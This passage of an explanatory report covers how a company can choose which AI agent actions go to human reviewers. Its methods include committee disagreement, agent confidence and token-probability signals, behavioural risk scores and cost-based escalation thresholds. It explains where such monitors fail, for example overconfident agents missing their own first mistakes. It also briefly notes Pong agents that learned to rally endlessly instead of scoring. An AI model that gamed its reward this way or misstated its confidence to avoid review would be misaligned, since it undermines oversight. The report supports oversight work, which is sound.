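- **Some model in the class is right about everything.** In Dasgupta's example with four groups of refunds, no single limit is correct, so enough labels would leave no model at all.
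- **The algorithm can draw models at random from all those that fit.** It must also draw them with roughly the right probabilities, though Freund and colleagues show that an error of a constant factor is tolerable.

Scoring models for agent actions violate all of these assumptions to some degree. Reviewers make mistakes, and nobody can sample evenly from all the neural networks that fit a set of labels. Freund and colleagues left noisy labels and imperfect model classes as open problems. The theory supports using disagreement to choose what people should label, but agreement doesn't prove that a scoring model is right, because real committee members can share a mistake.

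### Measuring disagreement

When a committee has more than two members, or its members give probabilities, a company needs to measure how much they disagree. Vote entropy does this using each member's preferred label. If *V*ⱼ of the *K* members vote for label *j*, vote entropy is −Σ (*V*ⱼ/*K*) log₂(*V*ⱼ/*K*). A committee of four scores 1 bit if it splits two against two, 0.81 if it splits three against one, and 0 if it is unanimous.

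Votes discard how confident each member is. A second measure keeps the probabilities and calculates how far each member's prediction diverges from the committee average. Let *p*ₖ(*y*) be the probability that member *k* gives to label *y*, and *p̄*(*y*) the average over all members. The mean divergence is

(1/*K*) Σₖ Σᵧ *p*ₖ(*y*) log₂(*p*ₖ(*y*)/*p̄*(*y*)).

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, reached an equivalent formula from another direction. They wanted the item whose label would most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Calculated directly, this means updating the model for every candidate item and every label it might receive. They avoided the work by rewriting the quantity, which is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, as a difference between two entropies of the predicted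 label:

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions.

The method is called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. Expanding the logarithm in the divergence formula shows that mutual information equals mean divergence when all committee members have equal weight.

The subtraction separates the two kinds of uncertainty that a single model's score mixes. The entropy of the average prediction measures total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members' predictions measures the uncertainty within each model, which estimates the aleatoric part. The difference measures disagreement between the models, which estimates the epistemic part that more labels could remove. In the refund game, each limit gives a definite answer for every refund, so the average entropy is zero and all the uncertainty is epistemic.

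The table compares four actions, each scored by a committee of four. All entropies are in bits.

| Members' chances that the action is wrong | Average | Vote entropy | Entropy of the average | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | tied | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
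| 0.001, 0.001, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

The top two actions have the same average, so uncertainty sampling based on the average would rank them equally. Every member is equally unsure about the first, as might happen with an action that splits reviewers evenly, so its mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Each member is confident about the second, with an entropy of only 0.29 bits, but two of them must be badly wrong. Its mutual information is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, and a label would show which pair to correct.

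The bottom two rows matter when wrong actions are rare, because most predicted chances of a wrong action are then far below 50%. In the last row, all four members would vote "acceptable", so vote entropy is zero. But two of them put the chance of a wrong action a hundred times higher than the other two do. This action scores well above the one in the third row on mutual information, since the members there differ only slightly around 50%. In the running example, where 1% of actions are wrong, vote entropy could miss many disagreements like the one in the last row.

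The split is only as reliable as the committee. When a refund's verdict depends on an unrecorded phone approval, the members of a well-trained committee will all predict close to 50%. Mutual information will then be near zero, which is correct because more labels on such refunds wouldn't help. But if each member has memorised different accidental details, their predictions will conflict, and the rule will keep selecting refunds whose verdicts no member can learn to predict.

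### Ways to build a committee

Since nobody can sample from all the models that fit the labeled data, practitioners build a few that differ in a chosen way, which determines the disagreements that can appear.

| Committee | What differs between members | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled data | The labelled actions each member learns from | One training run per member, on fewer distinct labels |
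| Separate training runs | The starting weights and the order of the training data | One training run per member |
| Dropout | The parts of one network that are switched off for each prediction | One training run, then repeated scoring |
| Different prompts | The instructions given to one language model | One model call per prompt for every action |
| Different base models | The design, training data and developer | Several models to run, each needing its own calibration |

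To resample the data, a company draws a separate training set for each member, picking as many labelled actions as it has, at random and with replacement. Each member misses about 37% of the actions. If the company has only one labelled example of some kind of wrong action, there is about a 70% chance that, in a committee of three, at least one member will have learned from it and at least one won't. Their disagreement can then draw attention to similar actions. However, every member learns from less evidence, which is a problem when wrong actions are already scarce.

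Training each committee member in a separate run lets every member use all the labels. The members still differ where more than one answer fits the labels, although networks that start from the same pretrained model may give the same answer there. A variant that needs less computation shares most of the network and separately trains only several small output sections, called heads. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, used 20 heads on one shared text encoder, so the most computationally demanding part ran only once per item. To keep the heads from becoming alike, their training method penalised each head for moving away from its own random starting weights.

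Query by committee relies on each label to reduce later disagreement, but labels don't change a committee made from prompts or ready-made base models unless the company adds them to the prompts or trains the models on them. Otherwise, the same actions would split the committee every day. Different instructions can also create disagreements about standards. Models given a cautious prompt and a pragmatic one may judge an action differently even when both interpret it correctly, as Turan's simulated reviewers did. Such committees may be more useful for deciding whether to stop an action as it happens.

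Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared several kinds of committee in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. The models learned from comparisons between two short trajectories of simulated robots and other agents. A program supplied the preferences and made some mistakes. Each method received 8 starting labels and then 60 more, chosen either at random or by mutual information from a pool of 150,000 pairs. The researchers measured the probability that the models gave to the preferred trajectory in new pairs, averaged over the course of learning on 12 tasks.

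Choosing which examples to label raised this score by 0.12 for a committee of five separately trained networks, a clear improvement. For a committee made with dropout, it lowered the score by 0.02, which could be chance. The dropout committee had 100 members, but its larger size did not make up for the less useful differences between them.

Zhou and Biyik's method keeps a running estimate of which network weights are plausible, and lets the weights vary in only a few directions. It can generate any number of committee members from this estimate, and it ran about five times as fast as the five-network ensemble. Choosing which examples to label, rather than picking them at random, improved its score by only 0.01. The reported differences imply that it scored about 0.04 higher with random labels than the ensemble did with chosen ones. On these tasks, with 60 labels, changing the learning method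 therefore improved the score more than choosing the labels did.

### Choosing which behaviour people compare

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is the most influential use of model disagreement to train agents. The researchers trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving them the score. Instead, people watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. A reward model learned to predict these preferences, and the agent learned to behave in ways the model rated highly.

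Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on resampled data to choose which pairs of clips to show people. They drew ten times as many pairs as they could show, had each model predict the preferred clip in each pair, and showed people the pairs where the predictions had the highest variance. In some tasks, this method led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random. They called their rule a crude approximation and said that the ideal rule would estimate how useful each answer would be.

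Another of their tests supports repeating the active-learning loop as an agent changes. When all the labels came from the beginning of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In the game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they repeated the same rally endlessly. A company that updates its agents has the same reason to keep labelling, since a committee trained on last month's actions may work poorly on this month's.

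Choosing what to label by the variance between reward models nevertheless became popular, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The benefit depends on how many labels a team already has when it starts using this method. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tested it on a simulated running robot. With 50 random labels to start, choosing further labels by disagreement led to a score of 41.6, compared with 34.2 for choosing them at random. The advantage was smaller with 25 starting labels, probably because they were too few to train a useful committee. It was also smaller with 100, probably because they were enough to train a good reward model without careful selection.

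It has been harder to reduce the number of labels needed from real people. When Zhou and Biyik replaced their simulated preferences with labels from a crowd of people, none of their five methods did better with chosen comparisons than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest this happened because the annotators had different preferences, which a model of one person's preferences can't represent. Reviewers at a company follow shared rules and may agree more than a crowd does, but a committee trained on their combined labels could have the same problem wherever their standards differ.

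The form of the question can also matter more than the selection rule. *LEMUR* (2026) reports only a modest gain from picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large as needed. With a fixed number of comparisons, the amount of behaviour each one covered made a bigger difference.

### A test with language models

Singhal and colleagues used query by committee to decide which comparisons need an outside label when training a language model. For each prompt, the model writes 20 responses, and each of the committee's 20 heads votes for the response it rates highest. The system calculates the vote entropy of each prompt in a batch of 128, then splits the batch into a high and a low group at the threshold that separates them most clearly. A separate, larger reward model, which stands in for a person, labels the prompts in the high group. The committee labels the rest. Disagreement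 among untrained heads is not informative, so the system starts by getting outside labels for 1,024 prompts.

The table compares the method with online DPO (a standard training method, used here with a label for every prompt) and SEA (an earlier method with a similar committee). The win rate is the share of responses that another AI model preferred to those of a fixed reference model, adjusted for response length.

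| Model | Method | Outside labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Online DPO | 64,000 | 8.8% |
| | SEA | 45,300 | 11.5% |
| | AERO | 27,300 | 11.7% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Online DPO | 64,000 | 12.9% |
| | SEA | 45,300 | 14.2% |
| | AERO | 31,500 | 15.3% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Online DPO | 38,400 | 40.5% |
| | SEA | 27,300 | 44.4% |
| | AERO | 18,300 | 44.4% |

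AERO used less than half as many labels as online DPO in every case, though for the two Llama models its win rates differed too little from SEA's to matter. AERO also required more computation than online DPO. For the smallest model, it needed about 160 hours of processor time over three runs, compared with 67 for online DPO.

AERO differs from online DPO in several ways, so this comparison can't show how much the choice of prompts contributed. Singhal and colleagues tested this more directly in a control experiment on the smallest model, where they chose at random which prompts got outside labels and kept everything else the same. Selection by vote entropy had a higher average win rate over the starting model than random selection at every number of labels, and did better overall in all three pairs of runs.

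The automatic threshold still sent about 46% of prompts for outside labels, far more than necessary. When Singhal and colleagues fixed the share at 15%, the model won 66.2% of comparisons with its starting version after 10,400 labels. With the automatic threshold, it won 63.8% to 64.6% after about 27,000. They ran the smaller share only once and ran the random control only at the larger share, so it is unclear how much careful selection helps with so few labels. For the company in the running example, a fixed review budget may be at least as good a guide to how many actions to review as the shape of the day's scores.

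Researchers disagree about whether to label pairs that are nearly tied. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) treats them as the most informative because they are the most ambiguous. AERO discards a pair if the average entropy of its heads' predictions is high, which usually means that each head gives both responses between a 29% and 71% chance of being preferred. In *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026) favour pairs whose trajectories differ, because two almost identical trajectories always look uncertain. A near-tie is worth labelling if one response is better but the model can't yet predict which, and not if the two are almost equally good. The choice mattered little in AERO, where removing the filter made performance only slightly worse.

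The committee's own labels were much less reliable than its agreement might suggest. Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 of them against the outside reward model, and only 76.4% matched, even though they came from prompts with low disagreement and from the pairs the committee was most confident about. The system trained the language model on these labels but never the committee itself, so that the heads could not reinforce their own mistakes. A company could do the same by keeping its committee's labels for unreviewed actions out of the committee's training set.

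## Measuring how uncertain a language-model agent is

Most of the scores described so far come from models trained on labelled examples. A company that has just started using agents has few labels, but it can get some measures of uncertainty from the agent itself. The agent's language model can state how confident it is, assigns a probability to every word it writes, and can attempt the same task several times. Researchers developed these measures for questions with written answers. All of them are harder to interpret for an agent, because it takes a series of actions, many of which change something outside the model.

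### Four signals and what they need

The table compares the four main signals. It largely follows *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey that also reports new experiments.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost | Main problem with tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text output | One more line per step, or one more model call | Success also depends on how the tool responds |
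| Token probabilities | The probability of each token | Almost none | They measure the wording of a call, not its effect |
| Agreement between samples | Text output | One more run per sample | Different actions can be equally good |
| Entropy over meanings | Text output and a way to group it | One more run per sample, plus comparisons | It is hard to define when two actions mean the same |

To get a stated confidence, the company tells the agent to write a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each action. This works with any model, but the scores tend to be too high. The wording of the request matters because an agent can give a high score for whether a search will find something relevant and a low score for whether the agent will finish the task. In a variant, the company shows the model a transcript of its work, asks whether the task succeeded, and uses the probability the model assigns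 to the word "True" as the confidence. An agent that reports low confidence won't necessarily ask for help, since models differ in how readily they do so.

A token is a word or part of a word, and some providers report the probability that the model assigned to each token it wrote. Suppose an agent writes a 30-token refund command. It assigns a probability of 0.999 to 29 of the tokens, because they are mostly fixed syntax, but only 0.5 to the token that names the customer, because a second customer is also likely. The geometric mean of the probabilities, a common score that corrects for length, is 0.98. A polite 30-token message in which every token has a probability of 0.9 scores 0.90 and so looks less certain, although most of the alternatives are harmless paraphrases. Multiplying the probabilities produces the same wrong ranking, with 0.49 for the refund and 0.04 for the message. The lowest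 single probability would correctly pick out the refund, at 0.5 compared with 0.9 for the message.

The company can estimate the agent's uncertainty without token probabilities by running the agent several times and measuring how much the results agree. It can resample only the next action or the whole trajectory, but whole trajectories usually require a test copy of the company's systems, because rerunning them on the live systems would repeat actions such as paying a refund. The runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to the agent's uncertainty, such as a tool that returns different results each time.

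The fourth signal, often called semantic entropy, groups the sampled outputs by meaning and calculates entropy over the groups rather than the exact texts. For ordinary sentences, a second model does the grouping by checking whether each sentence implies the other. Tool calls need a different test, such as comparing their results. If an agent writes four different database queries and three return the same rows, the entropy is 2 bits when each query is its own group, but 0.81 bits when the queries are grouped by result. As Lin and colleagues point out, even identical calls can return different results once the data has changed, and whether two browsing actions are equivalent depends on the agent's goal. Each kind of task therefore needs its own definition of "the same action".

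### Why step scores do not add up to a task score

Suppose an agent's confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated. The obvious way to estimate the chance that the whole task succeeds is to multiply the step confidences, but this can be badly wrong. Lin and colleagues show this with a task of two steps, both of which have to succeed. The outcome depends on one toss of a fair coin:

- If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, the task succeeds half the time.
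- If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the task never succeeds.

Each step succeeds half the time in both cases, so a stated confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying gives 25% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second. For two steps with success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both succeed is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

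where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. It is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Multiplication gives the right answer if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. In the coin example, that chance is 100% for the second step in the first case and 0% in the second. An agent would need to know how its earlier steps had turned out to report such a number, and it often doesn't.

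Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household where a planning program can find the shortest way to finish each task. They counted a step as correct if it did not make the remaining plan longer. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but the agent got all 20 right 62% of the time. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. Mistakes tended to cluster in the same trajectories, so more trajectories were free of mistakes than if steps had been independent.

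Overconfidence can distort the product more than correlation does. When Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four separate questions, its stated confidence in single answers was off by 16 to 20 percentage points on average, and the product for the whole chain was off by 36 to 53 points. In the one set-up with a measurable correlation between answers, compounded overconfidence had about ten times the effect of the correlation.

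These calculations all assume that one failed step ruins the task. Real agents can repeat a failed call or choose another route, so a product of step scores may predict the final outcome poorly even when it is calculated correctly.

### Stated confidence against the step number

An agent can also be asked directly for the chance that its whole task will succeed. To find out whether the answer is informative, Lin and colleagues compared it with a deliberately simple baseline, which predicts success from the number of steps taken so far. They used two tasks. In HotpotQA, agents had up to six steps to answer questions that require several pieces of information. In ALFWorld, they had up to 50 steps. The table gives the AUROC for predicting success, using predictions from every step:

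| Task | Model | Stated confidence | Step number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 | 0.768 |

Stated confidence did not consistently beat the step number. The small difference on HotpotQA could be due to chance, and on ALFWorld the step number was far better. Agents that succeed on ALFWorld tend to finish early, while those that fail often continue until they reach the step limit, so an agent still working at step 40 is probably failing. Llama's stated confidence was worse than guessing because it was usually higher in trajectories that failed.

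For a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, the step number was no better than guessing on the HotpotQA questions (AUROC 0.495), because the trajectories were so short and similar. The model's stated confidence ranked the trajectories significantly better, but it was too high at every step. A company would have to test both signals on its own agents, and the step number takes no extra work to record.

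Lin and colleagues recalibrated Llama's confidence against known outcomes, and the calibration error fell below 0.001. It fell only because nearly every prediction became the same number, which left the AUROC at 0.498, about chance.

In the ALFWorld runs, the agents were also highly confident in their first mistakes. In trajectories with at least one mistake, the first came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama, and the models' average stated confidence in that action was 86% and 84%. Both later returned to their pre-mistake state in about 60% of cases, but they completed the task in only 10% and 8%, because the detour had used up too many of their 50 steps. A rule that called a person when the agent's confidence was low would have missed most of these mistakes when help was most useful.

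### Confidence that becomes informative only at the end

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, examined when uncertainty signals start to predict failure. They tested five models, with between 27 billion and 1 trillion parameters, on three sets of research questions:

- **BrowseComp**: 200 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.
- **BrowseComp-zh**: 289 similar questions in Chinese.
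- **Humanity's Last Exam**: 157 expert-level questions from many subjects.

Each model attempted every question eight times, using a search tool and a web page reader, with at most 80 tool calls per attempt. The agent stated its confidence at every step, and the researchers calculated four measures from its token probabilities. They then cut the trajectories off at different points and tested how well each signal predicted whether the final answer would be right. This part of the study used only trajectories of at least 11 steps.

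At the last step, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 over the 15 combinations of model and question set. Halfway through, no signal had a mean above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the current one raised the halfway mean only from 0.60 to 0.62. Classifiers that combined all five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

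Li and colleagues also compared stated confidence with agreement between the eight attempts, using two of the models. Stated confidence did better on both web-search sets, although it needed only one attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, semantic entropy did better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.76 for one model and 0.82 against 0.74 for the other. Agreement between final answers can't serve as an early warning because it requires several finished attempts.

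The agents' stated confidence was far too high throughout. Halfway through, it averaged 77%, but only 31% of the trajectories went on to succeed. By the end, the average had fallen to 65%. The final figures rank trajectories well but are poor estimates of the chance of success.

One could object that the main prompt was about the chance that the next step would find relevant information, not the chance of a correct final answer. Li and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts about the final answer, using one model and two question sets. Stated confidence was again a weak signal until near the end.

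### Why agents change direction

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal mainly to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched first for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters who had taught a Nobel laureate, and finally combined the clues. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over these four searches, then rose to 85% when it found the right person. The low figures were of little use for judging the final answer because they applied to searches the agent was about to abandon.

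The researchers detected switches by looking for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp trajectories, compared with 37% of trajectories on Humanity's Last Exam. BrowseComp trajectories had an average of 8.5 switches each. These figures are probably underestimates, since the detector found only about three quarters of the switches that people had marked in a sample.

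Before an agent's last switch, the correlation between its stated confidence and the correctness of its answer was below 0.15 for every model and question set. Five steps after the switch, it was between 0.3 and 0.5. One model showed the same improvement on easy, medium and hard questions, which is evidence against question difficulty causing both the switching and the poor predictions. The comparison still doesn't prove that switching is the cause, because steps after the last switch are also closer to the end, when the agent has seen more evidence. A live monitor can't use the pattern directly, because it only becomes clear which switch was the last once the run is over.

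Coding agents changed direction less often, and their early confidence was more useful. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in which agents type commands into a computer, half of the trajectories contained a switch. The halfway AUROC for the three models tested was between 0.66 and 0.78. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands change files and settings, which makes it harder to abandon an earlier choice. Many company agents are closer to this case than to web research because they change records as they work.

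### Labelling finished work and stopping actions in time

The same signal can therefore be good for choosing finished trajectories to label but almost useless for stopping an action. Li and colleagues tested a rule that flags a trajectory when stated confidence is below 80%. At the last step, 95% of the flagged trajectories had failed, and the rule flagged 46% of all failures. Halfway through, it flagged 62% of the failures, but only 68% of the flagged trajectories went on to fail, barely above the overall failure rate of 62%.

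These figures come from tasks that agents usually fail, so they look better than they would where failures are rare. They imply that the rule flagged roughly 4% of successful trajectories at the last step and 48% halfway through. Suppose a company's agents finish 10,000 tasks, of which 100 fail, and the rule flags failures and successes at the same rates as in the original tasks. At the last step, it would flag about 440 tasks, including 46 failures. Reviewers who checked 200 of these at random would find about 21 failures, compared with about two in a random 200 of all tasks. With the halfway scores, they would find only two or three.

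Li and colleagues also compared two ways of using stated confidence to improve the agents' answers without human help. One method makes the agent rethink its plan whenever its confidence falls below 80% during a task. The other checks confidence only after the final answer. If it is below 90%, the agent is told that its answer was probably wrong and starts again from the beginning, for up to ten attempts. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both models on all three question sets.

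The two methods differ in more than timing, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from waiting. Restarting also works only if the first attempt did no harm. A research agent can discard a wrong answer and search again, but an agent that has refunded the wrong customer can't undo the payment by starting over, so confidence measured at the end comes too late to prevent the mistake.

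### Results for agents that use tools

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested the same kinds of signal on agents that act on behalf of users. Their four sets of tasks included customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. Five models each attempted every task once, then three more times to measure agreement. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the first run succeeded.

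| Signal | Extra runs | Mean AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| The model's verdict on its own transcript | 0 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement on the final message | 3 | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement on the types of action used | 3 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement on the outcome, judged by another model | 3 | 0.686 | 0.868 |

The means overstate how well signals with several variants perform, because they use whichever variant did best for each model and set of tasks. A company would have to choose a variant in advance. Token probabilities benefit the most, since Bouchard and Chauhan tried many ways of combining the scores from different steps. For one model on the telecoms tasks, averaging a score over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using the same score from the first step alone gave 0.23. In 91 of the 240 results for token probabilities,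 the AUROC was below 0.5, which means that the less confident trajectories were more likely to succeed.

Agreement on actions was slightly better than the model's judgment of its own transcript, but the three extra runs make the agent about four times as expensive to operate. The difference is also small compared with the statistical uncertainty, typically about ±0.10 for a single result.

One of the better measures of agreement divides the number of action types that two runs share by the number that appear in either. If one run looks up an order, pays a refund and sends a message, and another does the same without the refund, their agreement is 2/3. The measure ignores the details of each action, so two runs that differ only in which customer they refund agree completely. Having another model compare the outcomes avoids this problem, and Bouchard and Chauhan found its judgments fairly accurate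 when they checked them against the final state of the database. But agreement is misleading when most runs fail in the same way. For one model that succeeded on only 11% of telecoms tasks, the AUROC of this measure fell to 0.34.

Results for one kind of task may not carry over to another. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.5-27B's final stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 on BrowseComp. *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.49 on customer service tasks for an airline and 0.52 on those for a shop. One possible reason is that a wrong answer to a research question may leave visible gaps in the evidence, whereas an agent that breaks an airline's refund rules can finish with a satisfied customer and no sign of trouble. The airline set has only 50 tasks, however, and random scores had an AUROC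 of 0.44 on it, rather than the expected 0.5.

All the scores in the table use finished trajectories, so they have the same limitation as final confidence. Bouchard and Chauhan ran one small test that comes closer to checking an action before it runs. They had one model propose its next action several times from the same point in the conversation and measured how much the proposals agreed. Agreement predicted the success of the whole task with an AUROC of at most 0.59, and the test did not measure how well it predicted whether the next action was wrong.

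### Repetition and mismatched results

An agent's behaviour can show signs of trouble that its stated confidence does not reflect. In a further experiment by Li and colleagues, a second model read a research agent's trajectory as it developed and looked for warning signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the second model's risk score had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's stated confidence. Stated confidence was better only at the end, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81. The experiment tested one agent on one set of questions.

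Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, turned behaviour of this kind into a formula for customer service agents. At each step, it combines four signals:

- **Surprise** is the average of −log(probability) over the informative tokens. It leaves out common words, numbers and highly predictable tokens.
- **Repetition** compares the agent's current step with its recent ones. It multiplies their similarity in meaning by the share of words they have in common, and takes the highest result.
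- **Mismatch between action and observation** is 1 minus the similarity in meaning between a tool call and the result it returns.
- **Mismatch with the user** is the same measure, applied to the agent's message and the user's reply.

The repetition score multiplies two steps' similarity in meaning by the share of words they have in common, because an agent stuck in a loop repeats both. If two steps have a similarity of 0.95 and share all their words, the score is 0.95. An agent checking a list of different products might take steps with a similarity of 0.9 that share only 40% of their words, which gives 0.36. The word comparison ignores numbers, though, so looking up order 1001 and then order 1002 could still resemble a loop.

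A step's risk is the largest of the four weighted signals. The trajectory's score is a weighted average of its highest step risk and the mean of its few highest step risks. This keeps many ordinary steps from masking one bad step, which can happen when a method averages entropy over a trajectory.

Tayebati and colleagues tested the method with three models on the same airline, shop and telecoms tasks that Bouchard and Chauhan used. The method's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.81, higher than every other method's in the comparison, including stated confidence and semantic entropy. It also appeared to give early warnings. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the score crossed its alarm threshold within the first fifth of the trajectory in 97% of failed shop tasks.

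That figure counts only failed tasks, so a threshold that successful tasks also crossed could produce it. This model's AUROC on the shop tasks was 0.67. With that AUROC, if the scores of failed and successful tasks followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 97% of failures would also flag about 90% of successes. To judge an early warning, a company needs to know how often it interrupts tasks that would have succeeded.

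*From Sequence to Structure* presents a rival method and compares it with TRACER on six other models, using customer service, coding and general assistant tasks. TRACER's average AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.82 across the models. It beat the plain entropy of the token probabilities every time, but only by 0.02 to 0.05. The agent model therefore affected AUROC much more than the choice between these two scores did. A threshold set for one model may need to change when the company switches to another.

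Behavioural signals work best when an agent is visibly stuck or confused. If an agent refunds the wrong customer on its first attempt, it repeats no actions, and the tool's reply that the refund went through matches the command. TRACER also excludes the customer's number from the tokens it uses to measure surprise, so the score could stay low even if the agent was uncertain which customer to refund.

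## Deciding when a score is high enough to call a person

Once its actions have scores, a company still has to decide which scores should make an agent wait for a person. One way is to compare the cost of a review with the loss it prevents on average. Let *c* be the cost of a review, *L* the loss from a mistake, and *p* the chance that the agent's action is right. A review costs *c* every time, while letting the action run costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. The review is cheaper when *c* < (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

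*p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost if the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. In the running example, a two-minute review costs $2 if a reviewer earns $60 an hour. If a wrong action costs $50, the threshold is 1 − 2/50 = 96%, so the company should call a person whenever the chance of a mistake is above 4%.

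Calibration errors shift the threshold. If a score is 3 percentage points too high, an action that is right 94% of the time scores 97% and runs without review. Its expected loss is $3, so skipping the review loses the company $1 on average. If a score is too low, the company pays for unnecessary reviews.

Without a score, the company could only assign every action the average 1% chance of being wrong. Each action would have an expected loss of 50 cents, so no review would be worth its cost. If a mistake cost more than $200, the company should review all 10,000 actions. A useful score lets it review some actions and skip the rest.

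The formula is correct only if reviewers catch every mistake. If they catch only 80%, a review prevents 80% of the expected loss, and the chance of a mistake has to exceed 5% rather than 4% before a review is worthwhile.

### Actions with different stakes

Actions can differ widely even when their average loss is $50. Suppose one action is 60% likely to be right and has $5 at stake, while another is 99% likely to be right and has $10,000 at stake. Uncertainty sampling ranks the first higher because its entropy is 0.97 bits, compared with 0.08 bits for the second. Ranking by expected loss reverses the order, since the first has an expected loss of 0.4 × $5 = $2 and the second 0.01 × $10,000 = $100. If a review costs $2, checking the first action breaks even, while checking the second saves an expected fifty times the cost of the review.

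The same formula therefore gives each level of harm its own threshold:

| Loss from a mistake | Call a person if the chance of being right is below | Chance of a mistake at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 60% | 40% |
| $50 | 96% | 4% |
| $1,000 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| $10,000 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

The ranking can completely change which actions reviewers see. Suppose the day's actions include 300 payments like the second action and at least 200 small actions like the first. Ranking by uncertainty fills the list with small actions, and the 200 reviews find about 80 mistakes worth $400 in total. Ranking by expected loss fills it with payments, and the reviews find only about two mistakes, which together are worth $20,000.

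The highest thresholds are hard to apply precisely. To show with 95% confidence that a group of actions is wrong less than 0.02% of the time, reviewers would need to label about 15,000 of them at random without finding a mistake, which would use 75 days of the review budget. Few scoring models will have been tested that thoroughly. If actions with very high stakes are few enough, it may be more sensible to review them all than to rely on the difference between a score of 99.9% and one of 99.99%.

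Estimates of harm can also be wrong. If the company thinks a mistake would cost $500 when it would really cost $5,000, the expected loss is off by a factor of ten, even if the probability is well calibrated. Some harms, such as a leak of private messages, have no obvious dollar value. A company may not be able to justify anything more precise than a few broad levels of harm, each with its own threshold.

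### A fixed threshold or a fixed daily budget

With a fixed threshold, the number of reviews changes from day to day. If a faulty update makes agents less reliable, 900 actions might cross the threshold instead of the usual 200. Checking them would take 30 hours, and the company has less than seven hours of reviewer time. Either the agents then have to wait, or actions that need a review run without one.

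With a fixed daily budget, the number of reviews stays the same and the threshold changes. Reviewers check the 200 actions with the highest expected losses. On the day of the faulty update, the other 700 run unchecked, although each would have been worth the cost of a review. On a quiet day, when only 60 actions cross the $2 line, reviewers also check 140 that aren't worth the cost.

A company with a fixed review budget can use the expected loss of the last action on the list to judge whether the budget is the right size. If the 200th action has an expected loss of $9, one more review would save about $9 and cost $2, so the company should pay for more reviewer time. If the 200th has an expected loss of 30 cents, the company has more reviewers than it needs, at least for preventing losses.

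When some reviews take much longer than others, the company should rank actions by expected loss per minute of review. Reviewing a contract with an expected loss of $100 takes 30 minutes, which saves about $3.33 a minute. Reviewing a refund with an expected loss of $20 takes two minutes, which saves $10 a minute, so the refund should come first.

To apply a budget to a live stream of actions, the company can set the threshold at the score that 2% of recent actions exceeded and adjust it as scores change. It also needs a rule for when the budget runs out early. For example, it could let reversible actions run but hold payments until the next day.

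### Thresholds that language models apply without instructions

Many companies tell the agent to ask a person when necessary, which leaves the agent to apply its own threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold for eight language models. In their main tests, the models had to predict recorded human decisions: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer.

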